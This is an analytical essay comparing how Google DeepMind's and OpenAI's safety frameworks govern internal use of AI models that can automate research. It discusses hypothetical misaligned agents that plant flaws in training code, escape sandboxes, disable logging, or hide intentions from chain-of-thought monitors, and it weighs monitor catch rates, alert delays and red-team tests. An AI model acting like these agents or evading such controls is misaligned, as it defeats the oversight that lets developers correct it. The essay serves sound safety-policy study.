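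Google then tests the safeguards for both internal and external deployment, using automated evaluations, red teaming and threat modelling (working out how harm could come about). It describes building, testing and assessing as a cycle. If the red team found that an experiment's configuration file could switch off part of the logging, for example, engineers would close that route, the red team would try again, and Google would revise its estimate of the risk.

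The results go into the residual risk assessment and, because the model is at a CCL, into a safety case. Google lists factors that the assessment could weigh:

- how effective the safeguards are, for example whether tests suggest that outside attackers or the model itself are very unlikely to get round them
- how likely misuse or misalignment is and what it would lead to, including the chance that the model gains abilities after the assessment or that someone disables a safeguard
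- the scope of the deployment, since small, private deployments may be much less risky than large or public ones
- the model's propensity for misaligned behaviour, and how often related incidents have happened and how bad they were

In version 3.0, the scale of an internal use determined whether it needed a safety case at all. In version 3.1, small scale can still count in favour of a deployment during the assessment. The safety case for the 30 engineers could cite the fact that only 30 people have access. That is a good argument about misuse by staff, but a weak one about a misaligned model, which could plant the same flaw in a training run whether 30 or 30,000 people use it.

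For misuse CCLs, Google also considers whether other companies already offer a model that is as capable and less well protected. It sensibly left this factor off the list for ML research, since a rival's poorly protected model doesn't make Google's own training software safer.

Google's list of factors for a safety case omits the pace of research. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that ML research models might need measures beyond security and deployment safeguards, so that safety work and social institutions could keep up with faster AI development, and that it was researching what those measures should be. The two later versions contain no such measures, although version 3.1 mentions "structural" risks from ML research. Google introduces its factors as examples, so a safety case could also cover the pace of research. However, a case that covered only the listed factors could show that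 the model was aligned and well guarded without addressing whether anyone could keep up with its work.

The engineers can start using the model only after the reviewers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, meaning that the deployment does not increase the likelihood of harm too much.

After deployment, Google may update the safeguards, the assessment and the safety case in response to incidents or what it learns from "post-market monitoring". Material changes to the safety case go back to the reviewers. The term "post-market" doesn't fit a model that was never released, which suggests that Google wrote this step for released products and later applied it to internal use. For the 30 engineers, the equivalent would be the monitoring logs from their experiments. Google doesn't say how serious a problem in those logs would have to be for it to reopen the safety case.

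### Recommended security levels

Google handles theft of the weights separately. Since version 2.0, it has recommended a security level for each CCL, using a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Google DeepMind follows the scale's goals rather than RAND's lists of concrete measures, and acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale specifically for ML research risks. The recommended levels for ML research have stayed the same through three versions.

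| CCL | Recommended level | Measures the level may include in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Security Level 3 | Those of Level 2+, with controls to stop anyone getting at the weights alone, hardened infrastructure and barriers to moving data out |
| Automation | Security Level 4 | Those of Levels 2+ and 3, with isolation of the weights, stronger data-centre security and fewer points of attack |

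Google added Level 2+ to the scale in version 3.1. It combines RAND's Level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. Google says this may involve, for example, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

Google raises security from Level 3 at the acceleration level to Level 4 at the automation level because the weights alone would be more useful to a thief by then. The stricter measures would slow its researchers down a great deal. Google accepts that slowdown at the automation level, but treats the weights' lower value at the acceleration level as a reason against it.

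These recommendations matter for internal use because the two kinds of safeguard protect against different failures. The 30 engineers could use the model through an interface for months without being able to copy its weights, but this restriction would not stop the model from writing sabotaged code. Thieves would also still have reason to steal a model that behaves perfectly. The recommended security level applies even when the model is used to draft email, even if that use needs no safety case, because the weights are the same.

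### The lower threshold for stealth

Google promises periodic residual risk assessments for models at the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, which depends on a model's ability to evade oversight rather than its research ability. The assessments may consider how inclined the model is to misbehave, what it can do, and how good Google's defences are. They must also account for high-risk internal deployments, since misalignment can do harm through internal use. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google promises to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works).

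A model at this TCL doesn't need a safety case. In February 2025, Google loosely planned to require safety cases for deceptive alignment. It has now, in effect, promised a less demanding document. In other respects, version 3.1 is stricter than version 3.0, which set no explicit criteria for accepting this risk.

Google is less clear about when the assessment must happen. Its general process, which covers this TCL as well as the CCLs, requires reviewers to accept the residual risk before any high-risk internal deployment. Its description of the TCL mentions only periodic assessments, followed by safeguards if the risk is too high. The two passages are consistent if Google assesses the risk before deployment and again later. Someone who read only the second passage could conclude that staff may start using the model before it is assessed.

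Google can also accept the risk at this TCL if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. A model that can deceive its overseers could therefore pass if the evidence suggests it has no inclination to. This is reasonable in principle, since a model won't necessarily use every ability it has. But this TCL is defined by an ability to get round basic oversight, so good behaviour in basic tests is weaker evidence for these models than for any others. The GovAI post also says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model has reached the threshold, and calls this arguably the most important TCL to get right.

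Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google's framework had a second, higher level for models that might undermine human control even while the company monitored their reasoning. Google had no safeguard for that level and was still researching one. Version 3.1 dropped the level. A model that learned to hide its intentions from chain-of-thought monitoring would now stay at the TCL and would not need a safety case unless it also reached an ML research CCL.

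### Further development needs no safety case

Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 requires an accepted safety case for "further development". Some exemption of this kind is unavoidable, because Google has to run a model to test its safeguards, and it needs the results to write the safety case.

Google does not define the phrase, and development and use overlap in AI research. Suppose the 30 engineers say they are only evaluating the model, and that the best way to find out whether it can automate training experiments is to let it run real ones for a month. They would be testing the model and using it at the same time. Google's glossary describes internal deployments as "model releases restricted to Google employees", and the word "releases" suggests that one team has finished the model and handed it to others. A research team that used its own half-trained model might never release it in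 that sense.

Earlier versions of Google's framework included more control over this stage. Version 1.0 provided for pausing development as well as deployment when safeguards were not ready. Google DeepMind softened this in version 2.0, writing that a response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 mention no such hold. They still apply the condition on protecting the weights to further development, so a model at an ML research CCL should have strong protection against theft while Google is still training it, even though Google does not yet have to argue that the model's behaviour is safe.

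### Misuse thresholds and Google's own staff

Google requires a safety case for internal use only when a model reaches a CCL for ML research. When a model reaches a CCL for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, Google writes a safety case before external deployment but does not need one for internal use, even if the model has not yet learned to refuse dangerous requests.

Google DeepMind first explained this in version 3.1. It had concluded that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with the risk that insiders will misuse these abilities, and that it needs no further safeguards for now, though it continues to watch for such risks. The argument has some merit, because far fewer people are involved and Google knows who its employees are and can record what they ask a model, which it usually can't do to the same extent with the public.

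But in the same version, Google raised its recommended security for the misuse CCLs from Level 2 to Level 2+, partly to guard against insiders. The two decisions are compatible, because an employee who steals the weights can run the model where nobody monitors it, while one who misuses it at work may leave a record. Still, Google is trusting its background checks more to prevent misuse at work than to prevent theft. Google gives no evidence of how well those checks work against a determined employee, and a safety case would need that kind of evidence.

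The explanation also addresses only the risk from people, but a model with strong hacking abilities might cause damage inside Google without any employee intending it. Google's example of a high-risk internal deployment is building internal security infrastructure, and a model at the cyber CCL would be a natural choice for that job. If the model had not also reached an ML research CCL, Google could use it on its security systems without writing a safety case. The model would need at most the lighter assessment, and only if it had also reached the stealth TCL.

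## What OpenAI requires before internal use

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is very good at hacking. For a model that is very good at AI research, the main table of rules in its framework requires only security controls, though a second table in the same document may require more, depending on how one reads it. This gap is nearly the opposite of the one in Google's framework, which requires a safety case before risky internal use of a model that is very good at AI research, but not of one that is very good only at hacking.

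### The 2023 beta limited development

In the 2023 beta version of its safety framework, OpenAI planned to score each model twice in every risk category. Testers would first score a version without safeguards, tuned to be as dangerous as they could make it (the pre-mitigation score), then repeat the tests after adding safeguards (the post-mitigation score). OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. Since OpenAI counted only external release as deployment, a model that stayed inside the company was subject only to the development rule.

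OpenAI could not release a model to customers if it was still rated High for autonomy after safeguards, but its researchers could keep using and improving it. The company promised stronger security for any model rated High before safeguards, which might mean giving access only to named people or running the model in restricted environments. These measures would have limited internal use, though they were meant to prevent theft.

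The beta was much stricter at the Critical level. By the time a model reached it, OpenAI had to have safeguards ready that would bring the risk back down to High. Work that made the model safer could continue in the meantime. In one example scenario, staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes, so OpenAI stops the training until safeguards are in place.

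OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not start tasks at that risk level unless someone explicitly told it to. The safety blog ailabwatch called this "one extremely frustrating sentence on alignment" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The frustration is understandable because OpenAI didn't say what evidence would be good enough, and the sentence didn't cover a model that sabotages ordinary work its users have asked for.

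The scoring method also worked poorly for research ability. Training a model to refuse lowers its score on a weapons test without removing any ability OpenAI wants it to have. But OpenAI wants its models to help with research, so lowering a model's research score would mean making it worse at that work. Having a second model monitor everything the first one does might make the first much safer without changing its score. In version 2, OpenAI stopped re-running ability tests on the safeguarded model, a practice it called "flawed", and began to assess each safeguard directly.

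### Which internal models version 2 covers

Version 2 covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release externally
- any agentic system (one that acts over many steps with little supervision) that substantially advances the frontier of ability, including "significant agents deployed only internally"
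- an existing model whose conditions of use change so much that its reports no longer fit
- a small update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

The rules can therefore cover an agent that OpenAI never intends to release, which was unclear under the beta. But such an agent must be "significant" and a substantial advance, while a frontier model meant for release is covered without meeting those conditions. An internal agent that only matches OpenAI's best public model might not qualify as an advance, even if it has permission to edit training software.

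The rule on changed conditions could apply to that agent. If OpenAI's reports on a public model assume that customers use it through a chat window, and the company then gives the model an account on its research computers, those reports cover little of the new risk, and OpenAI should write new reports. But OpenAI's examples of changed conditions mostly involve customers, such as letting people fine-tune a model or releasing its weights. Google has no comparable rule for gradual changes in internal use.

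It is less clear when OpenAI must test a model that staff use for months before its release. Every covered model must go through OpenAI's automated tests "prior to deployment", but version 2 doesn't define deployment. Internal use seems to count, because OpenAI writes "external deployment" when it means release and describes some agents as deployed only internally. If so, the tests must come before staff start using the model. But a reader who applies the beta's definition of deployment could conclude that the tests only need to be finished just before release.

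If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, the company will choose a suitable checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) and apply the framework to it.

### The two reports

A Capabilities Report addresses whether a model has crossed a threshold. It contains the results of the automated tests and anything that should affect how people interpret them. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it replaces the Scorecard used in the beta version of the framework. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that more testing is needed.

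If the model has crossed, a Safeguards Report addresses whether people can use it safely enough anyway. The harms in question are extreme. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI says the report should include:

- the ways in which the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, with the safeguards and security controls that address each one
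- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the remaining risk
- any notable limitations of this information

Before internal use, OpenAI staff identify the plausible paths to harm, choose safeguards for each path, and decide how to measure each safeguard's performance and what level is good enough. They can reuse safeguards from earlier deployments, and OpenAI expects that most deployments will need few new ones. Reusing safeguards saves a lot of work for a new version of a chatbot, but it is riskier for research agents, because a monitor that worked on last year's agent may be too weak for this year's.

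The SAG also considers what models from other companies already make possible. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google leaves this comparison out for ML research, but OpenAI allows it in every tracked category, including self-improvement, where it makes little sense for internal use.

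### Five claims that a model will not cause harm

OpenAI separates harm by malicious users from harm by a misaligned model. For misaligned models, it lists five claims that a Safeguards Report could include. Each plausible known path to severe harm needs at least one claim that addresses it.

| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm by itself | Tests of long tasks done without human direction |
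| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations, with very few signs of deception or scheming | Attempts by red teams to provoke harmful behaviour, and records of past use |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions reliably, even vague ones, and the instructions rule out the harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| Reliable and robust system oversight | People and monitoring models detect and stop harmful actions | Trials with deliberately hostile agents, and studies of how well staff respond to alerts |
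| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to do the harm | Attacks on the system's protections, including easier versions of them |

A developer mostly can't make the first claim about an agent that does research, because such an agent is meant to work for long periods without direction. Restricting the agent's access helps more, but only up to a point, since an agent that runs training experiments must be able to change something in the training system.

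The two alignment claims are attractive because they would let OpenAI give the model more freedom, but they are hard to establish. A scheming model could behave well in tests, and OpenAI would accept "sufficiently minimal indications" of misbehaviour as part of the case. This reasoning rests on finding no problems, so it is close to the kind of argument that Feakins and colleagues criticised.

Oversight is probably the best basis for internal use, since the evidence for it does not depend on the real model's honesty. OpenAI suggests letting red-teamers train an agent to be as hostile as they like, or pretend to be the agent themselves. If the monitors catch nearly everything these attackers try, they may also catch a misaligned model, provided it isn't much cleverer than the attackers. OpenAI also proposes "canary evaluations", which test whether a model can get past weaker copies of the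 real security controls. If it can, the company has a warning before the model is able to get past the real ones.

ailabwatch welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment, but thought the proposed safeguards against it were inadequate. The blog also objected that OpenAI says little about how much assurance they must give, so that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment". That is largely right. OpenAI asks staff to set a performance threshold for each safeguard but never says how high it should be, so a monitor that has to catch 70% of attacks fits the format as well as one that has to catch 99.9%. OpenAI also calls its tables of safeguards and tests illustrative.

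### How close a Safeguards Report comes to a safety case

OpenAI does not call a Safeguards Report a safety case, although it refers once, in a table, to "the Safeguards case" without defining the phrase. But the two documents have much in common. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a safety case as specific to the setting in which a system will operate. A Safeguards Report also concerns a particular deployment, presents evidence about safeguards and ends with a judgement about the remaining risk.

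The Safeguards Report may lack a safety argument. Suppose a research agent could cause harm by planting flaws in training code, and the safeguard is a monitor that reads every change. OpenAI decides that the monitor must catch at least 95% of sabotage, and in a trial it catches 97%. The report can list the path to harm, the monitor, the threshold and the result, and every entry will look satisfactory even without that argument.

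Whether 97% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If staff shut the agent down the first time the monitor catches it, the agent has about a 3% chance of getting any flaws through. If alerts wait in a queue for a week and the agent makes 100 attempts in that time, about three flaws will get through. A safety case would have to explain which situation applies and why the trial resembles real sabotage. OpenAI suggests measuring how quickly people respond to alerts, so a careful team could include this explanation in a Safeguards Report, but a report without it could still cover everything on OpenAI's list.

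A good Safeguards Report could therefore be a safety case, while a minimal report would be closer to a table of safeguards and test results. OpenAI does not seem to think it has achieved full safety cases yet. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and proposed structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI already had people working on the method. Jasmine Wang, whom the company dismissed in October 2026, had co-led its safety cases programme, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

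The September guidelines would supply some of what the Safeguards Report lacks. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that a case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another member of the team then writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must respond to it. This is a good way to keep a case from becoming mere paperwork. But the guidelines cover whether to start or continue training, and they don't change version 2's rules on internal deployment. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

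### High research ability brings in only security controls

OpenAI's main table sets out the safeguards it expects at each threshold. At High, the requirements are quite different for its three tracked categories.

| Category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external deployment | None listed |
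| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external deployment | For "large-scale internal deployment" |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None listed | None listed |

OpenAI's reason for the cybersecurity rule is that a model that hacks well and works independently might break out of its sandbox or disable the monitoring. The company could then lose its ability to track and control every other risk. This is a good reason to want safeguards before internal use, since the sandboxes and monitors are OpenAI's own.

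OpenAI treats High self-improvement capability as a sign that AI progress may be starting to accelerate, and as a time to prepare for Critical. It does not present the model itself as especially dangerous. By the time a model reaches High, the company says, it will need to have made "significant progress" on large investments in safety research, operations and security. But the list of safeguards includes only the security part of those investments, so a company with strong security would meet the listed requirement even if it had neglected its safety research.

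Security controls can offer some protection against a misaligned model. OpenAI's standard for High includes limiting access to what each job requires, logging that access, and having more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure. If the company applies the approval rule to code written by agents, a second reviewer might spot sabotage. OpenAI requires these controls while a High model is still in development, earlier than any other safeguard at that level.

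Still, a research agent would not have to break through any of these safeguards. It could use the access its employer gave it to write flawed training code, and reviewers might approve the code because it looked normal. It may even maintain the sandbox that the hacking model would have to escape from. OpenAI's table includes no requirement to show that the agent is trustworthy, or that monitors would notice if it weren't.

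The table's short list of requirements applies to every model that reaches High but not Critical, which requires the ability to fully automate AI research. High starts at an assistant as useful as a mid-career engineer. Such an assistant may be too weak to sabotage anything cleverly, and requiring a full misalignment case for each one might slow research for little benefit, so the short list may have been reasonable in April 2025. But it would also apply to a model that does most of a research team's work and still needs people for the rest.

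### The Long-range Autonomy row

Version 2 has a second table, for what OpenAI calls Research Categories. These are abilities that worry the company but that it does not yet understand or measure well enough to track formally. One is Long-range Autonomy, a model's ability to cause a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, by carrying out a long series of actions without human direction.

The response in that row may close the gap. OpenAI would require a "misalignment" Safeguards Report if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Self-improvement is a tracked category, so the row, read literally, applies to a model that is High only in self-improvement. But there are at least two other ways to read it.

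The row may apply only to models that have Long-range Autonomy, which is the natural reading of a table that pairs each ability with a response. High-level threats in biology and cybersecurity are things a model could do, such as carrying out an attack. But in self-improvement, OpenAI's stated concern at High is that its own preparations might fall behind. It is hard to see how a model could carry that out, so a pure research model might never meet the definition of Long-range Autonomy, however independently it worked.

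The row may also describe a future plan. OpenAI titles the column "Potential response" and says that, as the category matures, it will decide how to set safeguard milestones for internal and external deployment. This suggests it had not yet set any, so even read literally, the row might not require the report to be ready before internal use.

It is similarly unclear whether every model with High cybersecurity capability needs misalignment safeguards before large internal use, or only the autonomous ones. In the main table, OpenAI mentions Long-range Autonomy when it explains the risk from models that can hack, but not when it lists the safeguards. Critics of OpenAI later raised this ambiguity about GPT-5.3-Codex, one of its coding models.

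The most sensible way to combine the tables is to require the misalignment report whenever a model is High in any category and can work independently for long periods. The cybersecurity row would then add the stricter requirement that safeguards meet OpenAI's High standard before large internal deployment. This reading gives each row a purpose and fits OpenAI's concern about models escaping control, but OpenAI doesn't state it explicitly.

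Another row concerns models that show an ability and inclination to undermine safeguards, for example by deceiving people or hiding weaknesses in safeguard code. If such a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, the safeguards case must hold up against that behaviour. This closely describes the danger from a research agent. But the requirement applies only if OpenAI has discovered the behaviour, so an agent that hides it well would not trigger the requirement.

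### The halt at Critical

For all three categories, OpenAI's rule at the Critical level is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken alone, this rule would let OpenAI resume once it had written the standard down, before building anything. But other passages in the framework require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI also has to meet the standard it writes.

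Version 2's halt is stricter than the beta's because OpenAI dropped the exception for work that makes a model safer, so the halt, taken literally, would also stop alignment training. But the beta required safeguards to bring the risk down to High, while Version 2 is looser and leaves the target for OpenAI to define later.

The rule also fits self-improvement awkwardly. "Further development" seems to mean further work on the Critical model. On that reading, OpenAI could stop training the model and say that it had halted development, while still using the model to design the next one, which is the capability that made it Critical. To be effective, the halt would also have to cover using the model for research. The heading of section 4.4, "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", supports this wider reading, but the text below it mentions development and does not mention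 internal use.

Section 4.4 applies to models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The company says its approach must withstand misaligned models and malicious people inside or outside OpenAI. It had no Critical models in April 2025 and wrote that it would "expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". The missing standard was therefore understandable, since OpenAI could add one when a Critical model was near.

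OpenAI did not update the framework in time. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out on 7 August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but it had not yet done so when its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to update first, so this was more a wrong forecast than a broken promise, although the forecast was its reason for not specifying the Critical standard.

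### Three models under OpenAI's rules

As in the earlier example about Google, suppose OpenAI wants to give a new internal agent to 30 engineers, who will let it design and run training experiments with little supervision. Assume that the agent is a big enough advance for version 2 to cover it and that internal use counts as deployment.

| The agent's abilities | Documents needed before the engineers start | Documents that depend on the reading |
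|---|---|---|
| High in self-improvement only | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report covering security controls | Misalignment Safeguards Report, under the Long-range Autonomy row |
| High in self-improvement and cybersecurity | The same two reports | Misalignment safeguards in the Safeguards Report, if 30 engineers count as "large-scale" or the Long-range Autonomy row applies |
| Critical in self-improvement | Capabilities Report; written Critical standards for safeguards and security; Safeguards Report showing that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | An updated framework, if one treats section 4.4 as a promise |

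If OpenAI did not apply the Long-range Autonomy row, the engineers could start work with the agent that is High only in self-improvement as soon as its security was good enough. Google DeepMind would need a safety case for the same work if the agent had reached the acceleration Critical Capability Level (CCL) in Google DeepMind's framework, though an agent could well reach OpenAI's High threshold before that.

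If the agent also has High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards required depend on whether its use is "large-scale", which OpenAI doesn't define. Version 3.0 of Google's framework has the same ambiguity. If "large-scale" refers to the number of employees, the 30 engineers could use the agent on training code without misalignment safeguards, but if it refers to the number of copies running, OpenAI might need those safeguards first.

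For the Critical agent, OpenAI would have to decide what a Critical standard is, build safeguards that meet it, and gather evidence that they work, as well as write reports. If the halt is read as covering research use, the engineers would have to wait until all this was done. If it is read more narrowly, only training of the agent itself would stop, but OpenAI would still need safeguards during development. The rule also depends on OpenAI recognising the agent as Critical before the engineers begin, and the lagging indicator would come too late for that.

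## Who approves internal use at each company

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they choose, decides whether staff may use a model that the company's framework covers. A group of senior staff advises on the decision but cannot block it. Google DeepMind's reviewers have more formal power, because a high-risk internal deployment must wait until they accept the remaining risk. Google no longer says who those reviewers are.

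### Google's unnamed reviewers

Google named no approving body in version 1.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said that bodies such as its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council would approve the response plan after a model crossed an alert threshold. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how Google was carrying out the framework.

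Google required an "appropriate corporate governance body" to find a safety case adequate before general release, but didn't say whether this meant one of the three councils. It probably did, since Google named no other bodies. Google also listed the councils with "and/or", so it was unclear whether one council's approval would be enough if another objected.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework no longer names the approvers. It requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the residual risk acceptable before a high-risk internal deployment. The same function can waive the full capability assessment for a small external release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

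The word "function" is looser than "body", which suggests a committee whose members can disagree with each other. A function could be a department or a single manager with the authority to approve internal use. Under this wording, Google could give the job to someone who also wants the model in use quickly.

Version 3.1 has a new three-sentence section on governance (4.1), which Google describes in its change log as an account of its internal governance structure. Google says it has a "well-established and comprehensive" structure, clearly assigned responsibility for risk at all levels of the organisation, and legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating problems. An internal deployment may therefore have to go through several kinds of review, but an outsider can't tell which reviewers can refuse approval, or what happens if the safety reviewers object and the lawyers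 do not. The two sentences on governance in version 2.0 were more informative because they named the councils.

In the results section of its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google writes that "we deemed" the model acceptable for deployment, without naming the body that decided. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical capability level (CCL), so nobody had to approve a safety case for it.

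Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases. It also describes the AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Unlike the similarly named AGI Safety Council, the AGI Futures Council advises management and the board on long-term opportunities and risks.

The Launch Review forum is the best guess for who would decide on an internal deployment, because Google's framework counts internal deployments as a kind of release and the forum approves releases. But Google describes the forum's work as launch review, and a research team may not think of using an unfinished model in its own training experiments as a launch. The 30 engineers in the earlier example might need approval from the forum, another committee, or a manager in their own part of the company.

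### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI describes its approval process in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. The company's leadership, defined as the chief executive or their designee, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the SAG needs, so the group can still give an answer when its members disagree. OpenAI calls the group cross-functional, but doesn't say how many members it has or reserve any seats for people outside the company.

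The process applies to every deployment the framework covers, which can include an agent that OpenAI never plans to release. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final determination. For an internal research agent that is covered, the steps are as follows:

1. Staff test the agent and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The SAG decides whether the agent has crossed a threshold or needs more testing.
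2. If the agent has crossed, the SAG receives a Safeguards Report and any other relevant material.
3. The SAG reaches one of three findings. It can be confident that the safeguards are sufficient and recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that they work, or find them insufficient and recommend changes.
4. Leadership makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk.
5. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision and ask leadership for reports. The board can reverse the decision or require a different course of action.

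When the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, it recommends stronger ones or different conditions for the deployment rather than refusing it outright. For the 30 engineers, it might recommend letting the agent design experiments but having a person start each one. OpenAI also wants the SAG's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable for a small fault in a monitor, but it could discourage the SAG from recommending a long delay when the whole plan is unsafe.

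OpenAI's leadership can reject any of the SAG's recommendations. It can also decide without the SAG taking part, since OpenAI says that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". This prevents the SAG from holding up an urgent decision, but OpenAI does not limit the power to decide without the SAG to urgent cases. Leadership could therefore approve internal use before the SAG had finished reading the reports. A model with High capability would still need sufficient safeguards before deployment, but leadership would also decide whether the safeguards were sufficient.

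If a severe risk develops quickly, for instance because OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety has changed, the company can ask the SAG to process a report urgently. The SAG chair should also work with leadership on any immediate response. OpenAI presents this fast track as a way to react to danger, so a team shouldn't be able to invoke it just to start using a new model sooner.

The board's power to reverse a decision is the strongest check in the process, but it normally comes after deployment. OpenAI doesn't need the committee's approval before a deployment, and Appendix B doesn't require leadership to tell the committee when it has overruled the SAG. Directors would hear about a public release, but they might not hear about an internal agent for months unless they asked. If they then reversed the decision, engineers would lose access to the agent, but any flaw it had already planted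 in a successor model would remain.

All five steps apply to a covered internal deployment, but OpenAI may not publish anything about the approval afterwards. It promises to publish test results and its reasoning for "major deployments", without saying whether an internal deployment can be major.

There are good reasons to leave the decision with the chief executive, because one identifiable person is then responsible and can order everyone else to stop. But the chief executive also has to keep up with rivals, and a research agent offers an immediate advantage while its risks are uncertain. The SAG is supposed to counterbalance this, but the same leadership decides each year whether to reappoint its members. Google's rule is stronger in this one respect, because a high-risk internal deployment can take place "only after" the reviewers accept the risk. But if Google's "function" turned out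 to be a senior executive, the two arrangements would be very similar.

### The board of OpenAI Ireland

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives a role to a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. OpenAI says that the Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes", but they do not approve individual deployments. OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for detail on who does.

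The Irish directors probably oversee very little internal use, because the document mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model will evade its overseers. An unreleased research agent could be one of those cases, but OpenAI does not say how it chooses them.

OpenAI may approve a model for internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. It records why the risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that justification, drawing on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). In the case of the 30 engineers, the justification might fail if the agent gained permission to edit its own monitoring software. The record would give the next reviewer a clearer reason to reopen the decision than a simple yes or no would.

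### Outside reviewers and staff

Neither company has to get outside approval. OpenAI says it will work with outside organisations to test a model's abilities if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". It makes a similar conditional promise about outside tests of safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may also ask independent experts, who may specialise in a field such as biology rather than AI, for their opinion of the evidence, and it then considers that opinion along with its other information.

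Google similarly involves outside experts "as needed". For Gemini 3 Pro, independent groups chose their own test methods, and Google says their findings informed its judgement about whether the model had reached a CCL. They tested an earlier version, which Google considered similar enough to the final one. Google says Apollo Research and the security firm Dreadnode were among the organisations that assessed the model. The UK AI Security Institute also had early access. This scrutiny was meaningful, but it took place around a public release, and Google makes no specific promise to bring in outsiders before its own researchers start using a model.

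OpenAI gives its employees more access to the process than Google does. It keeps a record of the reports the SAG receives and of the SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. OpenAI does not promise to share leadership's reasons, so an engineer could learn that the SAG had recommended against a deployment but not why leadership approved it anyway.

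Any OpenAI employee can also report a possible violation of the framework through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to take corrective action when they are correct. Google's framework has no equivalent reporting channel or promise. The escalation procedures in section 4.1 might let a reviewer take a problem higher up, but Google doesn't say whether an ordinary engineer could use them. Google may well have general channels for complaints, but it hasn't connected them to its safety framework.

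### Changes to the safety teams in 2026

Reviewers depend on other staff for evidence, and both companies reorganised some of those staff in 2026. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both agree that separate leaders now handle separate risks, and they mostly disagree about whether this is still a team.

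Appendix B doesn't mention the Preparedness team, so the formal approval process stayed the same. But the evidence that reaches the SAG may have become more fragmented. TNW argues that no single team now sees all the risks. This matters for internal research agents because the most worrying ones are good at both research and hacking. Two specialists could each find the risk in their own field acceptable and miss the combined risk, unless Jain or the SAG put their findings together. But TNW also points out that people can file warnings with a central safety team and then forget them. Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice more.

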